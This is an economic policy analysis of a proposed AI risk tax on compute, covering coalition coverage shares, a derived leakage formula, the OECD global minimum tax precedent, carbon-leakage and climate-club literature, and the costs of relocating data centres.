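The European Union could be the first to adopt an AI tax, but an EU tax would cover only about 4% of the world's compute. Bloomberg Government reports that Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for an AI tax across Europe and admitted he was unsure how to design one. EU tax laws need the consent of all 27 member states, so a single country hoping to host data centres could block the plan.

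However, Europe could tax more than its hosting share. Foreign developers want to sell to European customers, and a tax on those sales would apply wherever the models came from. To discourage risky training, the tax would have to vary with the compute or risk behind each model, because a plain sales tax would charge a small, harmless model and a frontier model the same amount on the same revenue.

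If every country except the United States and China joined, a coalition would cover at most about 18% of world compute. Without the Gulf, India and the other countries that are not US allies, it would cover about 10%. No government has proposed such a coalition for AI risk, but an existing tax shows how countries can go ahead without full participation and how the United States can weaken the result.

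### The precedent of the global minimum tax

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, worked with more than 140 governments to develop a 15% minimum tax. The tax was meant to stop multinational companies from escaping tax by booking profits in low-tax countries. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

Suppose such a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes profits at 5%. It pays $50 million there, $100 million less than the minimum. (This ignores an allowance for payroll and equipment.) Three rules determine who can collect the missing $100 million:

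1. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule.
3. If the home country does not either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

The group owes $150 million in each case. A country that refuses to tax the group's profits lets another government collect the money, so it gains little by staying out.

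An AI risk tax could have a similar backstop. If a developer trained a model in a country without the tax, any coalition member where the developer sold the model could tax the training. The members would have to agree on how to divide the charge so that the developer paid only once. They would also need records of the compute used abroad, and might require developers to supply them before entering their markets.

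The United States has largely removed its companies from the minimum tax's backstops. President Trump declared on taking office that the deal would have "no force or effect" in the country (Albany Advertiser, 2026). Congress then considered a retaliatory measure, Section 899, which would have raised taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes it judged unfair. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exclude American groups, and the United States dropped Section 899 (RSM).

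On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD's negotiating group adopted the terms. EY (2026) summarises them:

- Groups with American parent companies are exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule.
- They still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they operate.
- The exemption applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026.

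Each group can choose whether to use the exemption. Other countries could qualify in principle, but Alvarez & Marsal (2026) found that only the United States had done so when the package came out. The European Union has accepted the arrangement under its own minimum tax rules, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026).

If these terms applied to AI, a country could tax American-owned data centres on its own soil, but no other country could tax data centres in the United States if the United States chose not to. If every country except the United States took part, the tax would cover 28% of the world's compute by location, or 18% if China also stayed out. A tax on companies' worldwide holdings that exempted American groups would also miss most of the world's compute, because Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers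 own 71% of it.

The governments' official reason for the exemption was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). If the United States had its own AI risk tax, other countries could likewise recognise it as equivalent to theirs, and both systems could operate without a single treaty. Coverage could then approach 100%.

Someone would have to check that the taxes were equivalent. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon and 7.9% for Alphabet, well below the 15% minimum, though the comparison is inexact because the minimum tax is more lenient about rapid write-offs for equipment. Governments that want to avoid a trade dispute may still accept a weak equivalent. Critics quoted by RegFollower say the exemption favours powerful multinationals and is shifting momentum for global tax reform from the OECD to the United Nations.

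### A global tax on AI profits

The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the OECD framework by gradually raising the global minimum tax rate for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps from 15% to 25%. Countries would set their own rates for all other companies. The trust, a nonprofit that works on AI's economic effects, expects AI to shift income from workers to a few highly profitable companies. It roughly estimates that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year.

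The trust would also expand an unfinished part of the OECD plan that lets countries tax some of the profits companies make from customers there. For a company with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit, the first $10 billion of profit (10% of revenue) would stay under the existing rules. A quarter of the other $20 billion, or $5 billion, would go to the countries where its customers are. If France accounted for a tenth of the company's sales, it could tax $500 million. The trust would raise the quarter to as much as half, giving France up to $1 billion to tax.

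This would spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would be a poor tax on risk. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Under a tax on profits, they would owe nothing for a dangerous training run in a year when they lost money.

The trust acknowledges the political obstacles. American objections have stalled the plan to share out profits, and the minimum tax is going ahead without applying fully to American companies. The trust considers its proposal a long-term one that a change of government or an economic upheaval could make possible. Similar events, particularly a serious AI accident, might also create an opening for a risk tax, but it would help to agree on the tax base and measurement rules beforehand.

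### The same coalitions in 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that world AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. It gives the United States a little under 70% of that, China 15%, Europe slightly more than 5% and everyone else about 11%.

These shares mix hosting with ownership. The European figure comes from a database of data centres in Europe, including Norway and the United Kingdom, so it is a hosting share. The Chinese figure builds on Epoch AI's data about chip owners, so it is an ownership share. The American share is the remainder.

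The forecast is also in gigawatts, which overstates China's share of compute because its chips are less efficient. Europe 2031 notes that Chinese companies now own 11.5% of AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, so a Chinese gigawatt provides about 40% as much compute as one elsewhere. If the same ratio holds in 2031, China's 15 out of every 100 gigawatts will provide as much compute as 6 elsewhere, and the world's 100 will provide as much as 91. The American share then rises to 69 ÷ 91 = 76%, and China's falls to 7%.

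The forecast gives a single figure of 11% for the rest of the world, but it lists almost 24 gigawatts of large announced projects there. Canada and South Korea have 7.6 of those gigawatts, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have 8.5. Splitting the 11% in the same proportions gives the non-European allies about 3.5% and the Gulf about 4%. This probably understates the allies' share a little, because it leaves out smaller projects in countries such as Japan and Australia.

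The last column below uses an alternative in which Europe builds much faster and reaches 15%, mostly at the expense of the American share.

| Coalition | Late 2026 | 2031, gigawatts | 2031, H100-equivalents | 2031, gigawatts, with faster European growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| United States and allies | 82% | 78% | 85% | 79% |
| United States, allies and the Gulf | 82% | 82% | 89% | 83% |
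| United States and China | 82% | 84% | 82% | 74% |
| European Union (all of Europe in 2031) | 4% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Every country except the United States and China | 18% | 16% | 18% | 26% |

The H100-equivalent column best matches the late-2026 figures. Its 76% US share is also close to the 78% of new compute that, according to 何, the United States received in the first half of 2026.

The Gulf's contribution grows from 0.2 percentage points to about 4. That growth depends on very large projects that have barely started, and the projects already under way would give the Gulf only about 1% at the end of 2028. Even so, if a coalition left the Gulf out because its share is small now, the region could become a much larger untaxed site for frontier training within a few years.

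Faster growth in Europe would hardly change the coverage of a coalition of the United States and its allies, since most of the compute would move from one member to another. But it would reduce the coverage of a Chinese–American coalition by ten percentage points and give Europe much more say over whether a tax worked.

A more pessimistic estimate of the American share uses announced plans. In the Federal Reserve's data on planned clusters, which exclude China, the United States has only 54% of capacity through 2030. If China had 10% of the world total, the American share would be about 49%. This is probably far too low, because more than 90% of the planned capacity outside the United States and the European Union either has a completion date after 2027 or has no date, and many such projects never reach their announced size.

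Countries' shares of world compute may change more slowly after 2031. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in world compute will slow to about 25% a year. Each year's new chips would then make up a fifth of the stock, compared with 60% at the current growth rate. A country that had 5% of the stock but received 10% of new chips would reach 6% after a year, rather than 8% at today's rate, so the coalition would have more time to bring it in.

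## Working out the share a coalition needs

In a simple model of supply and demand, a coalition would need about 89% of the world's compute to keep leakage at 10%, if suppliers outside it respond to prices as strongly as customers do. That is more than the United States would cover with either its allies or China. The requirement falls to about 78% if outside suppliers respond half as strongly as customers, and rises to about 94% if they respond twice as strongly.

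### Deriving the leakage rate

Suppose data centres everywhere sell the same service, an hour of computing on a standard chip, in one competitive world market, where no seller is large enough to set the price. The coalition puts a small tax on every hour sold from its territory. Some taxed data centres cut back, so the world price rises. The higher price leads customers to buy less and untaxed data centres to produce more. The leakage rate is the increase in production outside the coalition divided by the fall in production inside it.

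Three quantities determine it:

- **θ (theta)** is coverage, so the share of world compute outside the coalition is 1 − θ.
- **σ (sigma)** is the price elasticity of supply outside the coalition, the percentage by which untaxed suppliers expand when the price rises by 1%.
- **δ (delta)** is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers worldwide cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Economists often write it as a negative number, but here it is positive.

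In a simple example, the world has 1,000 units of compute, 820 of them inside the coalition, and σ and δ both equal 1. If the tax raises the world price by 1%, suppliers outside the coalition add 1% of their 180 units, or 1.8, and customers buy 1% fewer of the 1,000 units, a drop of 10. Sales must equal purchases, so production inside the coalition falls by 11.8 units. Leakage is 1.8 ÷ 11.8, or about 15%.

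The same steps work for any values. When the price rises by 1%, outside production grows by (1 − θ)σ percent of the world total and purchases fall by δ percent of it. Production inside falls by the sum of the two, so the leakage rate is

L = (1 − θ)σ ÷ ((1 − θ)σ + δ).

The numerator is the increase in supply outside the coalition. The denominator is the total fall in supply inside it, which outside suppliers partly replace and customers partly give up. If customers bought the same amount at any price, δ would be zero and leakage would be 100%. If outside suppliers could not expand, σ and leakage would both be zero.

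The formula doesn't include the tax rate or the responsiveness of the taxed suppliers. These determine how much production the coalition loses, but they don't affect the share of that loss that reappears elsewhere. That share depends only on coverage and the ratio of σ to δ.

To find the coverage that keeps leakage below some ceiling M, set L equal to M and solve for θ:

θ = 1 − (M ÷ (1 − M)) × (δ ÷ σ).

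For a 10% ceiling, M ÷ (1 − M) is one ninth. If σ and δ are equal, the coalition can leave at most a ninth of the world's compute outside, so it must cover eight ninths, or 89%. The table gives the coverage needed for other ceilings and ratios.

| Highest acceptable leakage | σ/δ = 0.5 | σ/δ = 1 | σ/δ = 2 | σ/δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 78% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
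| 20% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| 30% | 14% | 57% | 79% | 91% |

The 10% ceiling is a policy choice, and it should be stricter if compute outside the coalition is more dangerous than compute inside it. If each outside unit carries three times the risk of an inside one, limiting the loss to 10% of the benefit would require leakage of at most 3.3%. If σ and δ are equal, that would require coverage of about 97%.

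### What the possible coalitions would leak

The next table applies the formula to the coverage of the coalitions that might form.

| Coalition | Coverage | Leakage if σ/δ = 0.5 | Leakage if σ/δ = 1 | Leakage if σ/δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, allies and China | 92% | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| United States with either its allies or China | 82% | 8% | 15% | 26% |
| United States | 72% | 12% | 22% | 36% |
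| Every country except the United States and China | 18% | 29% | 45% | 62% |
| European Union | 4% | 32% | 49% | 66% |

If outside supply is as responsive as demand (σ = δ), only the coalition with 92% coverage meets a 10% ceiling. If outside supply is half as responsive, 82% coverage is enough. If outside supply is twice as responsive, none of these coalitions is large enough.

Uncertainty about coverage matters less than uncertainty about the ratio. Coverage for the 82% coalitions could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 90%, which gives leakage of 19% to 9% when the ratio is 1. Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 2 increases leakage from 8% to 26%.

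ITIF's objection to an American compute tax also depends on a strong assumption about foreign supply. Under the formula, if the United States covers 72% of world compute, leakage reaches even 90% only if outside supply is about 32 times as responsive as demand. Foreign data centres would have to expand almost without limit in response to a tiny price increase.

A tax by a coalition that covers only 18% of the world's compute would achieve very little, even if its leakage rate of 45% seems tolerable. Suppose all suppliers are equally responsive and σ and δ are both 1. A 10% tax would then cut world compute by about 5% if every country charged it, by 4.1% with 82% coverage, and by 0.9% with 18%. Whenever suppliers inside and outside the coalition are equally responsive, the fraction of a worldwide tax's effect that the coalition achieves equals its share of world compute.

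A small coalition's tax is also more likely to backfire. With 45% leakage, a tax would increase total risk if compute outside the coalition were more than 2.2 times as dangerous as compute inside. With 15% leakage, outside compute would have to be about 6.6 times as dangerous.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that suppliers offer identical services. But customers may pay more for a data centre that is close to them, or one under laws they trust. If so, they will be slower to switch to an untaxed supplier, and leakage will be lower than the formula predicts.

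A tax on training alone could leak more, because a data centre can switch from serving customers to training models without buying more chips. Suppose the 180 units outside the coalition include 30 that train models. Switching another 15 to training would increase training there by half but use only about 8% of the chips. The supply of training can therefore be much more elastic than the supply of compute as a whole.

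The formula gives the leakage from a small tax. As the tax rises and production shifts outside the coalition, the untaxed share of the market grows, so each further increase causes proportionally more leakage. In the example with 82% coverage, if σ and δ stay at 1 and the tax is high enough to close every data centre inside, the world price would rise to about 2.4 times its old level. Outside production would grow by 244 units, from 180 to 424, replacing 30% of the 820 units lost inside. That leakage rate is about twice the rate for a small tax.

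Moving a data centre also has a fixed cost. A tax below that cost may drive away almost no sites, while a slightly higher one could cause several large sites to move at once. The formula would overstate leakage in the first case and understate it in the second.

The formula assumes that chip supply has no fixed limit. It treats supply inside and outside the coalition as separate, as if factories would make fewer chips when the coalition bought fewer. But in a shortage, factories already make all they can. If anyone may buy their output, every chip the coalition gives up will go to an outside buyer at a somewhat lower price, and leakage will approach 100% however high the coverage.

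But if export licences or a lack of electricity prevent outsiders from taking those chips, σ and leakage are both close to zero. During a shortage, the rules on who may buy chips can therefore matter more than coverage.

### Which countries to recruit, and whom to tax

The formula uses one elasticity for all countries outside the coalition, but some could expand much faster than others. Replacing (1 − θ)σ with the sum of each outside country's share of world compute multiplied by its own elasticity accounts for these differences.

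Suppose the United States and its allies form a coalition without China, which has 10% of world compute and an elasticity of only 0.5 because it has trouble getting chips. The remaining countries have 8% and an elasticity of 3, because they have spare power and welcome data centres. Both elasticities are invented. With δ equal to 1, the sum is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 3 = 0.29, and leakage is 0.29 ÷ 1.29, or 22%. Recruiting China would lower leakage only to 19%, while recruiting the other countries instead would lower it to 5%, even though they have less compute.

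Weisbach, Kortum and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion about fossil fuels in *Trade, Leakage, and the Design of a Carbon Tax*. They model one region taxing carbon while the rest of the world does nothing, and find that the region can use a simpler tax with little loss if its coalition includes the countries with the most elastic energy supply. This strengthens the case for including the Gulf states in a compute coalition while their share of compute is still tiny.

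Weisbach and colleagues also show that a fuel tax affects other countries differently depending on whether it falls on extraction or use. A tax on extraction raises the world price, so foreign producers extract more, while a tax on use lowers the world price, so foreign consumers burn more. The most efficient policy combines the two taxes, because their effects on the world price offset each other.

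A tax on data centres resembles the extraction tax, and a tax on the developers who rent them resembles the tax on fuel use. The leakage formula for a tax on developers is the earlier one with σ and δ swapped and θ as the coalition's share of demand. If the coalition has 82% of both supply and demand, and σ is twice δ, a tax on data centres leaks 26% and a tax on developers leaks 8%. If δ is twice σ, the tax on data centres leaks 8% and the tax on developers leaks 26%.

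A government that doesn't know the ratio could therefore split the tax between supply and demand. If the tax reduced both by equal amounts, the world price would not change, and nobody outside would have a reason to build or use more compute. The United States is well placed to do this because it has most of the compute and most of the leading developers. But a tax on developers works only if they cannot escape it by moving their headquarters or renting through a foreign subsidiary.

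Kortum and Weisbach (2025), in *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy*, add goods made with fossil fuels to the analysis. The best policy they find includes a tax on extraction equal to the full global harm and a lower tax on imported energy and goods. The AI equivalent would be a full charge on data centres in the coalition and a smaller one on models trained elsewhere and sold to its residents.

### Leakage estimates for carbon taxes

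Economists have spent decades estimating how much pollution moves when only some countries tax carbon, and a few have tested how that amount changes with the size of the coalition.

Böhringer, Fischer and Rosendahl (2011), in *Cost-effective unilateral climate policy design*, a study subtitled "Size Matters", simulated world trade and energy use with data for 2004. They began with a coalition of one member, the European Union, and enlarged it in four steps:

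1. The United States joins.
2. The other industrialised countries join, including Russia, Japan, Canada and Australia.
3. Brazil, South Africa, India and China join.
4. The rest of the world joins, which makes leakage impossible.

Each coalition aimed to cut its emissions by 20%, then cut further to make up for any leakage. With a carbon tax alone, leakage was 27% when the European Union acted by itself, and it fell as the coalition grew. But leakage was only 10% when the United States acted by itself. Size alone cannot explain such a large gap between two big economies, so a country's trade links must matter too.

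Böhringer and colleagues also tested border adjustments, which tax the carbon in imports and refund the tax on exports. These reduced leakage most effectively but became less valuable as the coalition grew. They saved $12 billion in costs worldwide when the coalition was the European Union alone, and two-thirds less when it included all the industrialised countries. A compute coalition with high coverage would likewise gain less from taxing models trained outside it.

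*The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) reports the results of a narrower study by the Energy Modeling Forum, which compares the work of different modelling teams. Several teams used the same data to simulate a coalition of developed countries that cut world emissions by 10%. Because the coalition and the data were the same, the spread in the results reflects differences among the models.

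*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies published between 2004 and 2012, and used a regression to separate the effect of coalition size from that of other assumptions. In that regression, enlarging a coalition from 15% to 71% of world emissions lowered leakage by about seven percentage points.

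| Estimate | Coalition | Leakage with a carbon tax alone | Leakage with border adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Size Matters" simulation | European Union | 27% | |
| "Size Matters" simulation | United States | 10% | |
| Energy Modeling Forum | Developed countries | 12% on average (5–19%) | 8% on average (2–12%) |
| Branger and Quirion, all studies | Various | 14% on average (typically 5–25%) | 6% on average (typically −5% to 15%) |
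| Branger and Quirion, prediction | Europe | 17% | |
| Branger and Quirion, prediction | Industrialised countries except Russia | 12% | |
| Branger and Quirion, prediction | The same countries and China | 10% | |

These results agree, but they are less independent than they appear. Of the 25 studies that Branger and Quirion combined, 14 came from the journal issue that published the Energy Modeling Forum's work. The regression explains only about half of the variation among the estimates, and its predictions have wide margins, with a 95% range of −3% to 22% for the largest coalition.

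All these figures also come from simulations. Branger and Quirion note that studies of the effects of real carbon prices had found no evidence of leakage at that time. The models may overestimate leakage, or the prices may have been too low to make companies relocate.

The carbon predictions put leakage at 17% for Europe, which has 15% of world emissions. Under the leakage formula, this implies a σ/δ of roughly 0.24. With that ratio, the formula predicts about 6.5% leakage for a coalition with 71% of emissions, while the regression predicts 10%. Leakage in the carbon models therefore falls more slowly with coverage than the formula implies.

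If compute leaked like carbon, the United States, with its 72% share, could keep leakage near 10% by itself. To keep leakage at or below 10%, a coalition would need 54% coverage under the formula with a ratio of 0.24, or about 71% under the regression.

Estimates for oil suggest that a coalition would need a much higher share. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2024) used published elasticities of supply and demand to estimate that when one producer withholds a barrel, global emissions fall by roughly 40–50% of what that barrel would have caused, because other producers replace part of it. If the replacement oil is about as polluting, leakage is 50–60%. A single producer's coverage is close to zero, so this corresponds to a σ/δ of about 1 to 1.5. At those ratios, limiting leakage to 10% would require coverage of 89% to 93%.

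### Why compute is probably closer to oil than to carbon

Most activities that emit carbon have to happen near the customer. Nobody can heat a German house by burning gas in Brazil, and *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) notes that the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. Only some industries, such as steel and cement, compete directly with foreign producers. A carbon tax therefore covers a lot of activity that cannot move, which keeps the leakage rate low.

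Frontier training has no such tie to its customers, so nearly all of it is open to foreign competition, as steel is. Carbon models suggest that this exposure raises leakage. Branger and Quirion found that leakage was about 3.4 percentage points higher when modellers assumed that customers switch easily between domestic and foreign goods than when they assumed that customers do not.

Compute can also shift faster than heavy industry. A steelworks may run for decades, but AI chips are replaced so quickly that developers can escape a tax by installing their next chips elsewhere. An estimate based on how much compute moved in the first year could be far too low by the third year.

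Countries that tax carbon cannot stop others from buying coal, but a coalition that includes the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could restrict the supply of advanced chips. If it did, σ could fall well below the values for oil, which would help the coalition.

Another reason for caution in using the carbon estimates is that an AI risk tax could be very large compared with the cost of a training run, so estimates for small taxes may be a poor guide to its leakage. Carbon models give conflicting results on whether more ambitious policies have higher leakage rates. Branger and Quirion cite work by Böhringer and colleagues in which Europe's leakage rate rises from 15% to 21% as its emissions cut deepens from 10% to 30%, and work by Alexeeva-Talebi and colleagues in which it falls from 32% to 27%.

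### Climate clubs and the incentive to stay out

A coverage threshold is useful only if enough countries will join. Each country would like to free-ride, letting the others pay to reduce a global risk while it keeps its own industry untaxed.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimates how far carbon prices fall short when governments consider only their own citizens. Each government sets a price equal to the global harm multiplied by its country's share of that harm, so with ten equal countries, each would charge a tenth of the right price. Using countries' actual shares of the world economy, Nordhaus puts the average at about 12% of the right price. Similarly, if a training run has an expected worldwide harm of $25 million and a country would suffer a quarter of it, that country would choose a tax of about $6 million.

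Voluntary agreements improve on this only slightly. When two countries agree to take into account the harm they do to each other, both raise their taxes and gain. As more join, the agreed tax rises further above what each member would choose for itself, and leaving becomes more tempting. A country that leaves saves most of its costs and still benefits from what the others do. In a simple version with identical countries, Nordhaus finds that the only stable coalitions have two or three members.

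In the "Size Matters" simulations, Böhringer and colleagues found that the gap between outsiders' and members' emissions, each compared with a world without the policy, widened as the coalition grew. They suggest that the last countries to join may therefore be less willing to accept the cost.

Nordhaus proposes a climate club to overcome free-riding. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, and each can meet it with a tax or a permit system. They then put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff penalizes countries for staying out, so it does not depend on how much carbon went into each product.

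In one example, the other high-income countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are annual gains or losses for the United States.

| | Joins | Stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion | Stay out, by $8.2 billion |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | Join, by $44.1 billion |

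With the tariff, an outsider loses $15.6 billion from trade, and a member gains $36.7 billion by collecting tariffs from outsiders. Because members gain from imposing it, the threat is more believable than most sanctions, which also hurt the countries that impose them.

Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 3% or more secured all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and at medium tariff rates the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. Bourany (2024) studies the same trade-off between carbon price and membership and finds that a larger club requires a lower carbon tax.

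Newer research favors penalties over border adjustments. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) calculate in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* that adding the best possible carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would achieve only 3.4% of what ideal global carbon pricing could. Lashkaripour's summary of that work, *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments*, concludes that club-style penalties can reduce emissions much more. For AI, this suggests that a charge on models from untaxed countries would protect the coalition's own developers but do little to make other governments join.

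A club could also let some members charge a lower rate. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) proposes a second tier of countries that charge only a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price and face tariffs if they refuse. The stable first tier in this model is the United States and the European Union, which together have about 76% of the world's compute. A lower rate might attract governments that want data centres, such as those in the Gulf. But it would also leave some reason to move compute there, so the gap between the two rates would have to be smaller than the cost of moving.

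The main weakness of these proposals is political. A uniform tariff conflicts with existing trade law, as Nordhaus acknowledges, so governments would have to amend that law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. The simulations also assume that outsiders do not retaliate. The dispute over the global minimum tax suggests that this is unrealistic for the United States. The Climate Club that governments launched at the UN climate summit in 2023 is much milder than these proposals. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, describes it as a forum for exchange on cutting industrial emissions.

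An AI club could penalise non-members by restricting their access to chips, which would also make it harder for them to expand their data centres. Unlike a tariff, refusing to sell chips costs the seller revenue, and the threat would not work against the United States.

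## Estimating how readily compute would move

Very little compute could leave a taxing coalition within a year, because chips already in use are expensive to move and a new site takes about two to four years to open. Much more could leave over five years, because developers have not yet chosen locations for most of the chips that will exist by then. In the leakage formula, the elasticity of supply outside the coalition is probably between 0.1 and 0.5 after one year. After five years, it is probably between 1 and 5 in countries that can get chips.

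### Running chips and future sites

If a tax applies where chips are located, a developer will move its compute out of the taxed area when the tax saved outweighs the drawbacks of moving. These drawbacks include lost time, more expensive power or financing, weaker security and less certain access to chips. They are much greater for chips already in use than for chips not yet installed.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. If the owner shipped the chips abroad and they sat idle for three months, it would lose about $600 million in revenue. A 3% tax on revenue would have cost $72 million a year, so the move would take more than eight years to pay off, while the researchers assume that chips last four years. Even avoiding a 6% tax for four years would not quite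 make up for the lost revenue, before counting freight, a new building and the fall in rental prices as chips age.

Power contracts can also hold a data centre in place. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted power capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Moving chips out of the United States also requires an export licence for many destinations.

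A developer could leave its own chips where they are and rent others abroad, but little frontier capacity is available to rent. According to *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), from the American law and economics think tank ICLE, AI labs and hyperscalers have already committed to multi-year deals for that capacity.

If a tax passed today, developers could still take it into account when choosing where to put roughly nine-tenths of the compute that will exist in five years. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up only 1% of the stock by then. All the chips installed by the end of the second year, mostly at sites that developers have already chosen, will make up about 6%, or 13% if the stock only doubles each year.

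### How long a new site takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from project approval to first operation in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates is fastest at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. The United Kingdom takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. Reaching full capacity takes about another year in every country. The estimates exclude the early work of finding a site and getting land permits.

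The American estimate of 24 months has the best evidence behind it. Among 20 American sites in Epoch AI's records, those that initially generated their own power took an average of 13 months, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because grid queues are growing and Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects. The estimate is the midpoint of the two raised figures.

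Figures for other countries are much less reliable. The figure for the UAE depends largely on Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE, which was still unfinished, and does not account for the war. The estimate for grid-connected sites in India relies mainly on two projects by one company.

### What delay, power and war cost in the Carnegie model

The researchers put these construction times into a financial model of a 100-megawatt site. For each country, they project 12 years of costs and revenue, add a final value of eight times average annual earnings, and discount everything at 6% a year after inflation. An American site is worth about $10 billion over its life.

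A one-year delay would cost that site $543 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for the loss of typical state tax breaks. Electricity matters less than people often assume because it takes less than 5% of revenue in the model's American case. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices worldwide.

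Discounting alone roughly accounts for the model's estimated cost of delay. Pushing ten billion dollars of value back by a year at 6% reduces it by 1 − 1/1.06 = 5.7%, close to the model's result. The estimate therefore largely omits the risk that a frontier developer who starts late will lose customers to competitors with better models. For such a developer, a year's delay could easily cost more than $543 million.

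In peacetime, a site in the Emirates is worth 3.5% more than the same site in the United States. The researchers also model two versions of the war with Iran:

- In a short war, construction takes six months longer, buildings and power equipment cost 10% more, and annual insurance premiums equal 0.5% of the capital cost. The Emirates then trail the United States by 1.7%.
- In a long war, the delay is a year, the extra construction cost is 20%, and premiums are 1%. The Emirates trail by 7.8%.

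The long war lowers the Emirates' position by about 11 percentage points. Roughly half of that comes from a year's delay, so the rest must come from insurance and construction costs. Insurance could cost more than the model assumes. The researchers cite one estimate, made after the fighting began, of $5 million for $100 million of cover, five times the rate in the long-war case.

### The break-even tax

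None of these costs affects a site's value as strongly as revenue does. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the value of a site by about 8.5%, or 1.7% for each 1% of revenue. The effect is larger than one for one because costs stay the same, so the extra money is nearly all profit. A tax on revenue works in reverse, and each 1% of tax removes about 1.7% of the value. The tax at which a developer would be indifferent between staying and moving is therefore

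break-even tax = percentage of value lost by moving ÷ 1.7.

If the only drawback of moving is a year's delay, the break-even tax is 5.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 3% of revenue. The table shows the same calculation for the model's other results.

| What moving would cost the developer | Value lost | Break-even tax on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Three months' delay | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| One year's delay | 5.4% | 3.2% |
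| Eighteen months' delay | 8.8% | 5.2% |
| State tax breaks in the United States | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Electricity at twice the American price | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| A site in the Emirates, short war | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| A site in the Emirates, long war | 7.8% | 4.6% |

These thresholds are low enough that the earlier example of a charge of 10 cents per H100-hour comes close to several of them. The model assumes a rental price of $10 an hour for a chip equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the charge would be 25 cents an hour, or 2.5% of revenue. It would reduce a site's value by about 4%. As the chip aged and its rental price fell to $5, the same 25 cents would be 5% of revenue.

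The country rankings also suggest that a small tax could matter. Without a delay, the United States ranks second to the Emirates. With a one-year delay, it falls to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A 3.2% revenue tax on American sites would hurt them as much as the delay, so the same four countries would rank ahead. The other five would stay behind because they are slower or more expensive.

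But developers do not choose sites by this ranking alone. Most new compute still goes to the United States, even though the ranking favors the Emirates in peacetime and implies that the United States would need a subsidy of about 2% of revenue to compete. American sites must have advantages that the model omits, such as easier access to chips and room to expand existing campuses.

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds no Emirati cost advantage for a similar 100-megawatt site. Total costs are about the same in the UAE and the United States, and energy is cheaper in the United States. The study does not account for differences in grid connection time, which are a large part of the Emirates' lead in the Carnegie model. It suggests that American companies may be going to the UAE for subsidies, for new business or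 as a hedge against delays at home.

### How far the break-even figures can be trusted

The calculation assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this against cloud prices in January 2026 and found that prices in most of their countries fell within a 10% band, while those in South Korea were 23% higher. Gaps of this size matter in the model, where 10% more revenue adds about 17% to a site's value, three times what a year's delay removes. However, these prices are for running finished models, which customers often want done nearby. The assumption is safer for training, because a developer can use the resulting model anywhere.

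It also assumes that developers can deduct the risk tax from their taxable profits. If they could not, and paid corporate tax at 21%, each percentage point of revenue tax would reduce a site's value by about 2.2%. A year's delay would then reduce the site's value as much as a tax of only 2.5%.

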